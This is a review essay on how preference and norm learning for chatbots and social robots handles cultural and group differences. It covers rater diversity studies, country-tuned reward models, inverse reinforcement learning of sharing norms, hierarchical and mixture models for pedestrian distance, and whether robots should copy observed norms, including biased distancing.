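PRISM was the first large study of how such ratings vary around the world. In late 2023, the team recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The models' rankings differed between regions. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the team found that rankings based on 100 people were unstable. The participants also chose their own topics, so people in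 different regions were not judging the same conversations.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, for example, people who were not men tended to be worse off. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole seemed to do at least as well as when a representative 100 chose, but people who were not white did worse. An average can therefore improve while a minority becomes worse off. No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even when only four were compared.

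The choice of raters therefore matters, and researchers don't recruit them evenly across populations. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reviewed 346 studies of data labelling and found that 72.8% focused on the Global North and 10.1% on the Global South.

### Differences within a country

Other differences between raters may matter more than nationality. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models in conversations of at least three turns. The team works at Prolific, which recruits people for research. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had almost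 the same score, so a small change in opinion could move them several places.

The best evidence on countries comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help in talking to their mother, and chose the best of four answers. For most prompts, the answers expressed different values, with some more traditional and others more secular, or some putting security first and others self-expression.

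People within each country disagreed a great deal, but the five countries had very similar distributions of opinion. This resembles the survey of interpersonal distance, in which the answers of the middle two-thirds of Croatians covered almost the whole range of national averages. Earlier surveys of values, however, found clear differences between countries on the same two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their prompts were about everyday matters, while the earlier surveys asked about subjects such as God and abortion. If they are right, people in two countries might want the same help with a difficult conversation and still disagree about religion.

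For everyday requests like these, training a separate model for each country would solve little of the problem, because each model would still pool people who disagree.

The survey also showed a problem that adding raters would not fix. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. People can't choose a traditional answer if none is offered, much as a pedestrian in a narrow passage can't show a preference for 2 metres of room. When the team asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time.

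They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree.

### What does one group's feedback do for another?

A direct test would be to train a reward model on one country's ratings and measure how well it predicts another's. The closest studies instead compare a country-specific model with a general one.

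Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tuned a general reward model separately on the PRISM ratings from each of seven countries. They then tested how often each tuned model agreed with other raters from the same country, where guessing would score 50%.

| Country | General model | After tuning on that country |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
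| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

Tuning on local data helped in six of the seven countries, most of all in Mexico. But it was also the model's first training on PRISM's unusually controversial conversations, so ratings from Chile might have helped just as much in Mexico, which this comparison doesn't test.

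*PLURAL* (2026) measured people's preferences rather than agreement scores. In a blind test, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared answers from country-tuned models with answers from the original model. The probability of preferring the tuned model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not statistically significant. The probability was lower when the tuned models were compared with a model trained on Community Alignment data, at 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. People seem to like models adapted to their country, but the study did not test whether Indians would also prefer the Japanese model to the original one.

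Local training also helps with questions about local customs. In *CRISP* (2026), reward models trained on culture-specific preferences were better at picking culturally appropriate answers than general reward models, including much larger ones.

The choice of whose ratings to use can affect the rated behaviour without detectably affecting other behaviour. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared models tuned on different groups' feedback. Models tuned on women's ratings of toxicity produced slightly less toxic text than those tuned on men's, but the two did not differ detectably in emotional awareness.

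Pooling can also do harm when the hidden difference is in the raters' instructions rather than the raters themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds. Discarding the helpfulness ratings did not solve the problem, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer.

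### When pooling helps

Much of what people want is shared, and pooling lets that part be learned from far more data. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers' choice between morals for a story depended partly on their culture, but more on whether the moral suited the story. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compared one model for everybody with a version adjusted to each person. When people picked the odd one out of three faces, the shared model predicted their choice 58.8% of the time, where guessing would score 33%. Adjusting it to each person raised this to 65.0%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from the shared model.

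According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled scores still rank the options by average utility even when people disagree, provided that their opinions vary in the same random way around the average for every option. The robot example doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree far more about passing at 0.8 metres than at 1.3 metres.

Whether to pool also depends on how much local data there is. An engineer in Croatia who wants the average distance people there prefer from strangers could use a precise British average, but it would be about 9 cm too low. Croatians' answers have a standard deviation of 28.7 cm, so the average from a random sample of *n* Croatians will typically be off by 28.7/√*n* cm. With 11 people, that is less than 9 cm, so asking 11 locals is better than using the British average. If the two countries differed by only 3 cm, it would take more than 90 people.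 Argentina and Romania differ so much that one local person's answer would usually be a better guide than the other country's average.

That calculation is for a single number. A neural network that has to learn how people turn, slow down and follow one another needs far more data than one town is likely to provide. Some of those habits, such as avoiding a collision, are probably similar everywhere. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) presents an IRL method that learns one reward for the task, shared by everyone, and a separate reward for each way of doing it. Pedestrians in Towns A and B could share a reward for reaching the station without bumping into anyone but have different weights for closeness.

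Pooling does worst with conventions. Suppose an engineer merges equal numbers of recordings from Michigan, where people keep right, and Tokyo, where they keep left. If each local habit is equally strong, half of all walkers pass on each side, so the estimated preference for either side is ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, even though most people in both places follow a rule. If 80% of the recordings came from Tokyo, the robot would keep left in Michigan too. Adding more recordings in the same proportions would not correct either error, but labelling each recording with its location could.

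## Can a system learn each group's norms separately, or adapt to a new group?

Once every recording has a group label, an engineer can fit a separate model for each group. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with two groups of Americans. They studied generosity in a video game, but the same method would work with passing distances.

### Sharing onions

The team recruited 300 adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research describes Latino culture as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to help others more. Everyone played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which chefs cook and deliver onion soup against the clock. The participant's chef had a much shorter walk to the onions than a second chef, who worked in the other half of the kitchen. Participants could leave an onion on a "cooperation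 bridge" for the second chef, but this used up time they needed for their own soups. Unknown to the participants, the second chef was a bot. It asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In the first 60-second round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained a separate neural network on each group's play, using Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner's deep version of maximum-entropy IRL. They cut the play into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when someone picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. About one onion in six went to the bridge. The networks received 18 numbers describing each moment, such as where the chef stood relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. For comparison, the team also trained one network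 only on the sequences that ended in sharing and another only on the rest.

In all four reward functions, an onion in one's own pot was worth 1 point. An onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 points in the Latino group's function, 0.08 in the White group's, 1 in the sharing-only function and 0 in the no-sharing function. The rewards learned by IRL put the two groups in the right order, but the Latino reward is more than three times the White one, although Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions. This isn't necessarily an error, because rewards don't have to be proportional to behaviour, but reading the two numbers as measures of how much each group cares about others would be misleading.

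The team then tested the reward functions in six new kitchen layouts. In three of them, sharing took fewer steps than cooking. For each layout, the team divided the average learned reward for sharing an onion by the average for cooking with it. The ratio was higher for the Latino group's agent in all six. But people had played only in the original kitchen, so there is no data on how much either group would have shared in the new ones.

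A second test replaced onions with money. The agent started with 5 units and another agent started with 2. At each of 100 steps, both paid expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the first agent chose whether to give 1 unit to the other. Every few steps, the first agent received 5, 10 or 15 units in pay and the other received 2. The agent trained on Latino data gave more often than the one trained on White data.

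This result is weaker than it sounds, because the team linked onions to money by hand. They treated an onion in one's own pot as "I have the resource" and an onion in the other chef's hands as "other agent has the resource", then carried the rewards over. The two agents differed only in the reward they got whenever the other party had money, which was 0.27 points for one agent and 0.08 for the second, so we would expect the first to give more. The test shows that a reward function can work in a new task once a person has matched the parts of the two tasks, but not that Latino people give away more money than White people do. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing that on people, and they cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it as a local gift-giving tradition.

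### How different were the two groups?

The standard deviations were 0.28 onions per soup for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, so the gap of 0.10 between the averages is only about 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about six times in ten. The scores can't follow bell curves, because nobody can share a negative number of onions and the standard deviations are larger than the averages. Many people in both groups probably shared none. An agent that shared the Latino average would be too generous for many Latino players and not generous enough for some White players, so fitting a separate model to each group would still combine people who differ in how much they share.

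Some of the gap may reflect gender rather than culture. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group, and women shared less than men. Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender as twice the size of the difference between the groups. On that figure, the imbalance would account for at least a third of the raw gap. The difference between the groups remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and politics, but they trained the agents on the uncorrected data, so the "White" reward function partly reflects that group's higher share of women.

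The situation also strongly affected how much people shared. In a second round, participants played the disadvantaged chef, and half of them had a partner who gave them onions. When that half returned to the easier side for a third round, they shared about twice as much as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. By then, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. A minute with a helpful partner had changed how much people shared by at least as large a factor as the initial difference between the two groups.

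Both groups also lived in the same country, and sharing cost them no money because their pay did not depend on the soups they delivered. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in a University of Washington article that a company could tune its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. Nobody has tested whether people prefer the agent trained on their own group, which such a company would most want to know. Even an agent that people liked might have learned norms it should not follow, a problem the next section discusses.

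### Finding groups without labels

A robot usually can't tell which group a stranger belongs to, and nationality or ethnicity may not be the division that matters. A mixture model infers the groups from behaviour instead. The engineer chooses a number of groups, say two, and gives each one rough starting weights. The program calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, given how they moved, then refits each group's weights, counting every person in proportion to those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the weights barely change.

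In the previous section's Town A, 60% of people passed a stranger at 0.5 metres, compared with 2% in Town B. Someone from a mixed crowd who passes at 0.5 metres is therefore 30 times as likely to come from Town A as from Town B. These percentages would help a program sort people by town, but it doesn't know them at the start. If it records each person passing only once, it has only the combined split of 31, 38 and 31%, which a single group could also produce.

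A system can detect that a crowd is mixed by observing each person in two encounters. In the mixed crowd, about 50% of people would choose the same distance both times, compared with 34% if everyone belonged to one group with the combined split. Working out what each group is like generally takes at least three encounters per person. Overhead cameras on a concourse can follow people through three or more encounters, but a delivery robot that passes each stranger once can't collect this data.

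*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of grouping with preference learning. The engineer first names the values that matter, which for pedestrians might be personal space and a short route. Each person then looks at pairs of recorded paths and says which one does better on each value and which they prefer overall. The program uses these answers to learn one score for each value, shared by everybody, and a separate set of weights for each group.

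Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge how many groups there should be by how often a group's ranking of the paths agrees with its members' own rankings, and by how much the two most similar groups disagree. Adding groups tends to improve agreement within groups, but the new groups differ less and less, which worsens the second measure.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. That is reasonable for a value like taking a short route, but doubtful for one like politeness, which might mean keeping well clear of people in one city and not making a show of avoiding them in another. The tests used simulated societies, so they can't show how often the assumption holds among real people.

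*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that learns how much weight a person gives to each value, one person at a time. One of its two simulated tests involved drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. This test was difficult because the values were correlated, so a route that did well on one often did well on another. Corridors pose a similar problem. If every path that leaves more room is also longer, it is hard to tell whether someone who takes a shorter path likes closeness or dislikes walking.

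The groups a mixture model finds may not be cultures. When two equally large groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, their combined distribution has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The Latino and White players were 0.4 standard deviations apart, and Britons and Croatians were about 0.3 apart in the 42-country survey. A mixture model of the onion data would more likely separate people who share from people who don't, with members of both ethnic groups in each. On a pavement, it might separate people in a hurry from people out for a stroll. That division could well be more useful for choosing how a robot should move, and pooling people who want the same thing does little harm, whichever voting rule the fitting method is equivalent to.

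### Borrowing from other groups

On its first day in a new city, a robot has almost no local data. A hierarchical model lets it borrow from places it already knows. The model assumes that the groups' averages vary around an overall average, and that the people in each group vary around their group's average. The overall average then serves as a first guess, or prior, for a new group:

estimate = (1 − *k*) × prior mean + *k* × local average

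*k* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Here *n* is the number of local people observed, *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation across people in the same group, and *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the group averages.

Suppose the prior mean for the distance people prefer from a stranger is 135 cm, *τ* is 20 cm and *σ* is 40 cm. These numbers are illustrative. *σ*²/*τ*² is then 4, so the prior counts for as much as four local people. If the robot observes four people who prefer 100 cm on average, *k* is 0.5 and **the estimate is 117.5 cm**. If it observes 36 people with the same average, *k* is 0.9 and **the estimate falls to 103.5 cm**. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior shrinkage. It limits how much a robot changes its behaviour when the first few people it meets are unusual.

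The 42-country survey suggests a similar ratio. Its national averages span about 64 cm, which implies a *τ* of roughly 15 cm if they follow a bell curve, and *σ* among the Croatian participants was 28.7 cm. People within a country therefore vary only about twice as much as the national averages do, so the prior again carries as much weight as about four local answers, and a few dozen easily outweigh it.

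A bad prior causes errors that shrink as local data accumulate. If people in the new city prefer 100 cm but an engineer uses the survey's misleading figure of 135 cm as the prior, the system would leave them 17.5 cm too much room after four observations and 3.5 cm too much after 36.

The same approach works for the weights in a reward function. A city with few recordings gets weights close to those of other cities, and its weights move away from theirs as recordings accumulate. But the engineer needs data from a fair number of groups to estimate *τ*. Two groups, as in the onion study, would give almost no idea of how much groups vary in general.

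Shrinking towards an average makes no sense for conventions. The average of a country that keeps left and a country that keeps right is the middle of the corridor, which suits neither. A better prior allows only "keep left" and "keep right", starting as equally likely. If 80% of people follow the local rule, each person who passes on the left multiplies the odds of "keep left" by four. After three such people, the odds are 64 to 1. If only 60% follow the rule, the robot needs to see about ten more people on one side than on the other to reach the same odds. It might therefore need a little longer in places like Japan and Singapore, where Marpally and colleagues found weaker tendencies.

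### Learning where to start

Meta-learning searches for starting weights that a program can quickly adapt to a new group. The program takes one group from its training data, corrects its weights using a few of that group's recordings, and measures its errors on that group's other recordings. It then changes the *starting* weights so that those errors would have been smaller, and repeats the process with another group. After many groups, the starting weights may not fit any of them well, but a few corrections should be enough to fit a new one.

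The two towns show why the starting point matters. The pooled weights, 0.54 on closeness and 1.22 on detour, fit the mixed crowd perfectly. The weights halfway between the two towns' own, 3.32 and 7.46, fit it badly. From either starting point, the program then makes a single correction, with a step size of 10, after it sees how people in one of the towns walk. The table shows the predicted percentages passing at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

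| Starting weights | Before the correction | After correcting for Town A | After correcting for Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31, 38, 31 | 78, 18, 5 | 4, 27, 69 |
| Halfway | 18, 63, 18 | 64, 33, 3 | 3, 52, 45 |
| Real percentages | – | 60, 38, 2 | 2, 38, 60 |

Starting from the halfway point, the prediction for Town A is almost right. The prediction for Town B is somewhat worse than when starting from the pooled weights, but the total error over both towns is about a third smaller. Another drawback of the pooled start is that correcting it for Town A gives a closeness weight of −2.07, which would mean that people there enjoy being near strangers.

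Real systems have far more weights than this, so they need many groups to learn a good starting point. ACME's eight sites are nearly all campuses, so a program trained on them to adapt to new sites might adapt well to another campus but poorly to a street market. It might do better than the predictors that performed so badly when Marpally and colleagues tested them on ACME, but with only eight sites, few would be left to test it on.

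### Asking people

Asking people what they want is faster than watching them, and a well-chosen question can also separate explanations that fit the same recordings. Suppose a robot is in either Town A or Town B and can ask one person which of two paths they would take. If people's answers match how they walk, 97% of those in Town A would choose 0.5 metres over 1.5, and 97% of those in Town B would choose 1.5. Either answer therefore favours one town by about 30 to 1. A choice between 0.5 metres and 1 metre is less useful, because an answer of 1 metre favours Town B by only 2.4 to 1. A program that keeps several candidate reward functions can look for the question for which their predicted answers differ most, much as the method of Villin and colleagues chooses where to record.

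Direct feedback from people also has limits. Some of the people in Freiburg who taught a robot by pushing it let it pass at distances they later called too close. People who stop to answer a robot's questions may also like robots more than most people do. A delivery robot can't question everyone it passes, although a hospital robot that meets the same nurses every day could learn a lot by asking one question a week. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* describes a system called SELFI that keeps learning online from people's evaluations.

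Some robots look up a person's group instead of asking what they prefer. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a greeting robot for conferences that scans a visitor's badge and looks up their nationality. It bows to visitors from Japan, makes a namaste gesture to visitors from India and invites Americans to shake hands. The robot does not guess nationality from appearance. If it finds no badge, it nods, says hello and keeps a conservative distance.

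The robot interacts with people between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away, whatever their nationality. Hussain and colleagues call this range consistent with Hall's social zone, although that zone starts at 1.22 metres. They acknowledge that they have run no user studies and that a robot's bow could seem patronising. They suggest letting visitors choose a greeting when they register. That would be an improvement, and the robot would not need the nationality table for visitors who chose one.

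### Planners that take instructions

Most learned planners must be retrained to change their behaviour, even if the operator already knows the local norm. The planner in *SoGuDiff* can be adjusted without retraining, using four settings between −1 and 1 that control how much room it leaves, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way and how carefully it avoids going through groups. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Its training paths came from a conventional planner, not from recordings of people, and each path varied only one setting.

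In 500 simulated scenes, the settings worked as intended. The robot's passing side was scored from 1 (always as in right-hand traffic) to −1 (always the opposite), and changing the setting from one extreme to the other moved the score from 0.76 to −0.71. Changing the room setting from −1 to 1 raised the average clearance from 2.27 to 3.28 metres. An operator who specifies several norms at once will get less of each, because the settings had weaker effects when combined. With all four at 1, the clearance was 2.87 metres and the side score was 0.41.

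The room setting changes the size of a personal zone from about 0.5 to 3.7 metres, using Hall's distances. National averages in the 42-country survey range only from about 0.76 to 1.4 metres, so an operator would need a fairly exact figure to use the setting for national differences, and the planner can't supply one. The tests also provide little evidence about comfort. The simulated pedestrians avoided each other but ignored the robot, and although the team filmed a real robot using the different styles, they report no ratings from people who met it.

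A written instruction could replace numerical settings. Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. The review of such models in navigation describes VLM-Social-Nav, which gives a model the robot's camera view and instructions about social navigation. It converts the model's advice into a cost, adds this to the costs for obstacles and distance to the goal, and lets an ordinary planner choose the movement. *SoGuDiff* notes that an engineer can reword the instructions for other conventions, such as by adding that people here keep left. This requires no local recordings. It works better for choosing which side to pass on than for setting distances, because few people could say in a sentence how much room strangers in their city like.

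If the instructions don't mention the local norm, the model has to rely on whatever its training data contained. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as a "proxy for the average human". The system finds three to six collision-free paths, draws them on the camera image and has the model pick the one that would disturb people least. OpenAI's GPT-4o was good at this but too slow, so the team trained a smaller model on 4,851 of its choices. The "average human" is therefore whoever GPT-4o's training data represent. This is another case of pooling, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much weight each country gets.

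Fang and colleagues tested the system on a four-legged robot in four social situations. It spent less time in people's personal space than the planners they compared it with. They chose measures of interruption partly to rely less on surveys, so the results don't include the opinions of the people nearby. They based the four situations on the idea that many encounters follow common patterns. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out cases where local norms differ.

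Instructions have limited control over a robot's movement because large vision-language models are slow. They take from a few tenths of a second to several seconds to respond, according to the review, while a robot among people needs to adjust its movement about ten times a second. A faster, conventional controller therefore steers the robot. In Fang and colleagues' system, this controller is a modified version of ORCA that doesn't receive the instructions, yet it partly determines the robot's final distance from a person. Models newer than GPT-4o may judge scenes better and faster, but an engineer would still have to make sure that the controller follows the same norm.

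### Leaving extra room while uncertain

A robot with no instructions and little data can start by leaving more room than its estimate of what the average person wants, then reduce the margin as it learns. The hierarchical model gives a way to set this margin. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before to show how much room would be enough for 90% of people, assuming bell curves.

| Local people observed | Estimated average | Room that is enough for 90% |
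|---|---|---|
| None | 135 cm | 192 cm |
| 4 | 117.5 cm | 172 cm |
| 36 | 103.5 cm | 155 cm |
| Unlimited | 100 cm | 151 cm |

Learning about the group reduces the distance the robot leaves by about 40 cm, mostly by correcting its estimate of the group's average. Even with unlimited data about the group, the robot would have to leave 51 cm more than the average person wants, because people in the same group differ. Only information about the individual could reduce that margin, such as detecting that someone is already stepping aside.

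This requires more space. If a robot and a pedestrian each keep their centres 30 cm from the wall, they can be at most 1.4 metres apart in a corridor 2 metres wide. None of the distances in the table would fit. The robot would have to wait until the corridor was empty, and in a busy building it might wait all day. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. People may also have to squeeze past the stationary robot more closely than they would have passed a moving one.

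*SoGuDiff* gives a mild example from simulation. The robot ran out of time in 4% of scenes at the neutral setting, in 5 to 9% when it left more room, and in none when it left less. These scenes were not especially crowded, and the paper warns that very cautious settings can make a robot freeze in a dense crowd.

Caution can also prevent a robot from learning what people find comfortable. A robot that always leaves 2 metres gets no data on whether people would be happy with 1. Observing how closely people pass each other may not be enough, because they may want a different distance from a machine. To learn more, the robot has to come a little closer now and then, preferably with people who have agreed to take part.

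A robot passing a person must choose left or right, with no cautious option in between. The best it can do is slow down and show its choice early. People in the first section's hallway experiment preferred robots that showed their side early.

### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ most in what someone must know before the robot arrives.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed from the new group |
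|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | A label for every person | Enough recordings to train a whole model |
| Mixture model | The number of groups, or a rule for choosing it | Several choices by each person |
| Hierarchical model | Averages from a range of other groups | A few observations, then more |
| Meta-learning | Recordings from many other groups | A few recordings |
| Asking people | Questions that separate the likely preferences | People willing to answer |
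| Style settings | The local norm as a number | Nothing |
| Instructions to a vision-language model | The local norm in words | Nothing |
| Wide margin | How much people vary | Space, and patience |

Style settings and written instructions take more work than the last column suggests, because somebody has to find out the norm first. A few minutes of watching a corridor is enough to learn which side people pass on, but learning what distance from a robot they find comfortable takes the kind of local study that the other methods try to shorten. An engineer could combine the methods by asking a few dozen local people, shrinking the result towards figures from other cities, and entering the adjusted distance as a style setting.

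None of this work has yet shown that people prefer a robot adapted to their group. Oliveira and colleagues trained agents on real people's choices but did not ask anyone to judge the agents, and neither *SoGuDiff* nor Fang and colleagues report ratings from the pedestrians their robots met. The evidence on comfort is more encouraging for robots that adapted to one person at a time, as in the virtual reality study described earlier.

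A simple trial could test whether tuning a robot to a group makes its members more comfortable. Researchers could tune one version for each of two cities, run both versions in both cities, and ask pedestrians how comfortable they felt without telling them which version they had encountered. If the local version raised ratings by 0.4 standard deviations, about 100 people per version in each city would usually be enough to detect the difference.

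## Should a system copy the norms it observes?

People can be comfortable with a practice that harms somebody else. So even if pedestrians rated a locally tuned robot as more comfortable, that would not show that the robot ought to follow the local norm.

### The argument for copying

Oliveira and colleagues, who trained agents on the play of Latino and White Americans, argue that a system should copy the norms it observes. Cultures have different values, so a universal moral code for AI is hard to construct. Children learn their community's values by watching and taking part, and an AI system working in a community could do the same. Cultures also change, which favours a system that keeps learning over one with fixed rules.

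The argument for copying observed norms is strongest when it is about who should choose the norms. An engineer who refuses to copy Tokyo's pedestrians must still give the robot some way of moving, and it will probably resemble what people do in the engineer's home town. People in Tokyo have a better claim to set the rules for their own pavements than the engineer does.

The lack of an agreed universal code is only weak support for copying local norms, though. Cultures can disagree about many things and still agree that a robot shouldn't knock people over. Most of the disagreement in the five-country survey of chatbot preferences was between people in the same country, so if disagreement rules out a universal code, it should rule out a Brazilian one too. "Do as the local people do" is also a universal rule, and the fact that people behave that way isn't enough to justify it.

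The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Children don't learn only by watching how people move, because adults also tell them off, answer their questions and explain the rules. A parent may scold a child who makes a show of avoiding a stranger, but a camera above the street would record only the detour. Children also reject some of what they learned as they grow up. Oliveira and colleagues themselves cite evidence that children acquire racial biases by watching adults, and they accept that an AI system could acquire prejudice in the same way.

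### Experiments on distance and race

Prejudice might show in behaviours such as the distance people keep from each other. In an experiment reported in *The Nonverbal Mediation of Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in Interracial Interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974), White interviewers met Black and White job applicants whom the researchers had trained. The interviewers gave Black applicants shorter interviews, made more speech errors with them, and showed them less "immediacy", which covers closeness, eye contact and leaning forward. A University of Oregon course summary, *Word, Zanna, & Cooper*, confirms that physical distance was among the differences.

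In a second experiment, trained White interviewers treated some White applicants the way the Black applicants had been treated in the first, and others the way the White applicants had been. Those who got the colder treatment seemed more nervous, were judged to perform worse, and sat farther away in return. Because all the applicants were White, the treatment explains the distance better than a cultural preference for more space does.

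In *The Space Between Us*, Goff, Steele and Davies (2008) asked White male students at Stanford to arrange three chairs for a "comfortable conversation" with two partners they had seen only in photographs. In the first study, with 82 students, those expecting to discuss racial profiling sat about 2% farther from Black partners than from White ones, adjusted for how widely they spaced all the chairs. In the second, with 47 students, the difference was about 8%. It disappeared when the experimenter assigned the students an opinion and said the partners would know it wasn't their own.

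Goff and colleagues conclude that the students were afraid of seeming racist. Scores on a racism questionnaire did not predict where they sat, and neither did scores on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair faces of each race with good and bad words. These results are weak evidence that prejudice played no part, because a study of 47 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The main finding is also uncertain. FORRT's *The space between us*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the work, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015.

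Other experiments give more direct evidence of prejudice. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti, 2022) describes a study by Dotsch and Wigboldus (2008) of 33 White people in the Netherlands. Participants kept farther from a virtual figure with Moroccan features than from a White one, and their implicit attitudes to Moroccans predicted the difference. But the sample was small, and Tassinari and colleagues note that implicit tests in general have been severely criticised. In another virtual environment, McCall and colleagues (2009) reported that how people positioned themselves around Black men predicted later aggression towards them, but found no such relationship for White men.

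The average effect is probably small. *Dyadic Interracial Interactions* (Babbitt, Toosi and colleagues) combined 108 samples totalling 12,463 participants, mostly Black and White Americans. Same-race pairs showed friendlier nonverbal behaviour than mixed-race pairs, but the correlation was only 0.09, and the gap had narrowed over the decades. That figure covers all nonverbal behaviour, so the effect on distance alone could be larger or smaller.

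### What a faithful learner would reproduce

Most of the pedestrian recordings in earlier sections contain only positions, and a program can't learn from positions alone to treat people differently by race, though a neural network that learns from camera images could.

Suppose walkers' closeness weight in the worked example rises from 2.17 to 2.67 when the person they pass belongs to a stigmatised group. The share passing at half a metre then falls from 20% to 15%, and the average clearance rises from 1.05 to 1.10 metres. If the program can tell the groups apart, IRL will recover both weights correctly. A robot that copied this bias would score slightly better on tests of resemblance to the walkers than a robot without it.

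The robot could also discriminate more consistently than the people it copied. If the effect on distance were equivalent to a correlation of 0.09, a randomly chosen encounter with someone from the stigmatised group would have a wider gap than a randomly chosen encounter with someone outside it only about 55 times in 100. But a robot that always takes the path with the lowest penalty doesn't reproduce the randomness in people's choices. If it can adjust its path by a few centimetres, it will give members of that group a little more room every time.

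A few centimetres may not bother anyone on a pavement, but the second interview experiment suggests a more serious problem. People who are treated more coldly may keep their distance in return, and an engineer who fits a separate model to their group could then mistake this for a preference for more room. A robot meant to be considerate would then keep away from them.

### Do people endorse the norm or only comply with it?

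In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they ought to. They don't have to approve of the norm themselves. Everyone could follow a norm that nearly everyone privately dislikes, because each person thinks the others support it.

In the delivery robot's second city, where strangers pass at half a metre, researchers could look for three kinds of evidence.

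| Evidence | If people endorse passing at half a metre | If they only comply |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers about how close people ought to pass | Half a metre is fine | More room would be better |
| Guesses about how others would answer | May match their own view | Others would find a wide gap rude |
| Behaviour after learning that others wouldn't mind a wider gap | Stays much the same | The gap widens |

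The third kind is the most informative, because it doesn't rely on people describing their own motives. Researchers could survey the users of a building, post the results in only one of two corridors, and compare the clearances. Both corridors would need to be wide enough for people to move apart.

Discriminatory distancing would probably fail this test at the start. Few of the Stanford students would have said that people ought to sit farther from Black partners, or that their friends expected it. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) found that White participants' self-reported prejudice predicted how they deliberately evaluated a Black partner relative to a White one, while an implicit measure predicted blinking and reduced eye contact. So people's spontaneous behaviour can differ from the views they would defend. If nobody thinks the extra distance is right, it is a habit rather than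 a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, and respect for local culture gives no reason to copy it.

Some distances that depend on group membership are different. Tassinari and colleagues also describe a study of 46 Iranians watching actors in 360-degree video, in which religious participants preferred more distance from actors of the opposite sex than non-religious participants did. Many of the religious participants might well defend that distance as proper. Requiring a system to treat men and women identically would override their view, though a robot may have no sex for the norm to apply to.

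Endorsement isn't enough to justify copying a norm, however. Many White people in the segregated American South openly approved of keeping apart from Black people, so researchers using Bicchieri's questions would have found a real norm there. Researchers therefore need to ask both the people who keep their distance and the people they keep it from.

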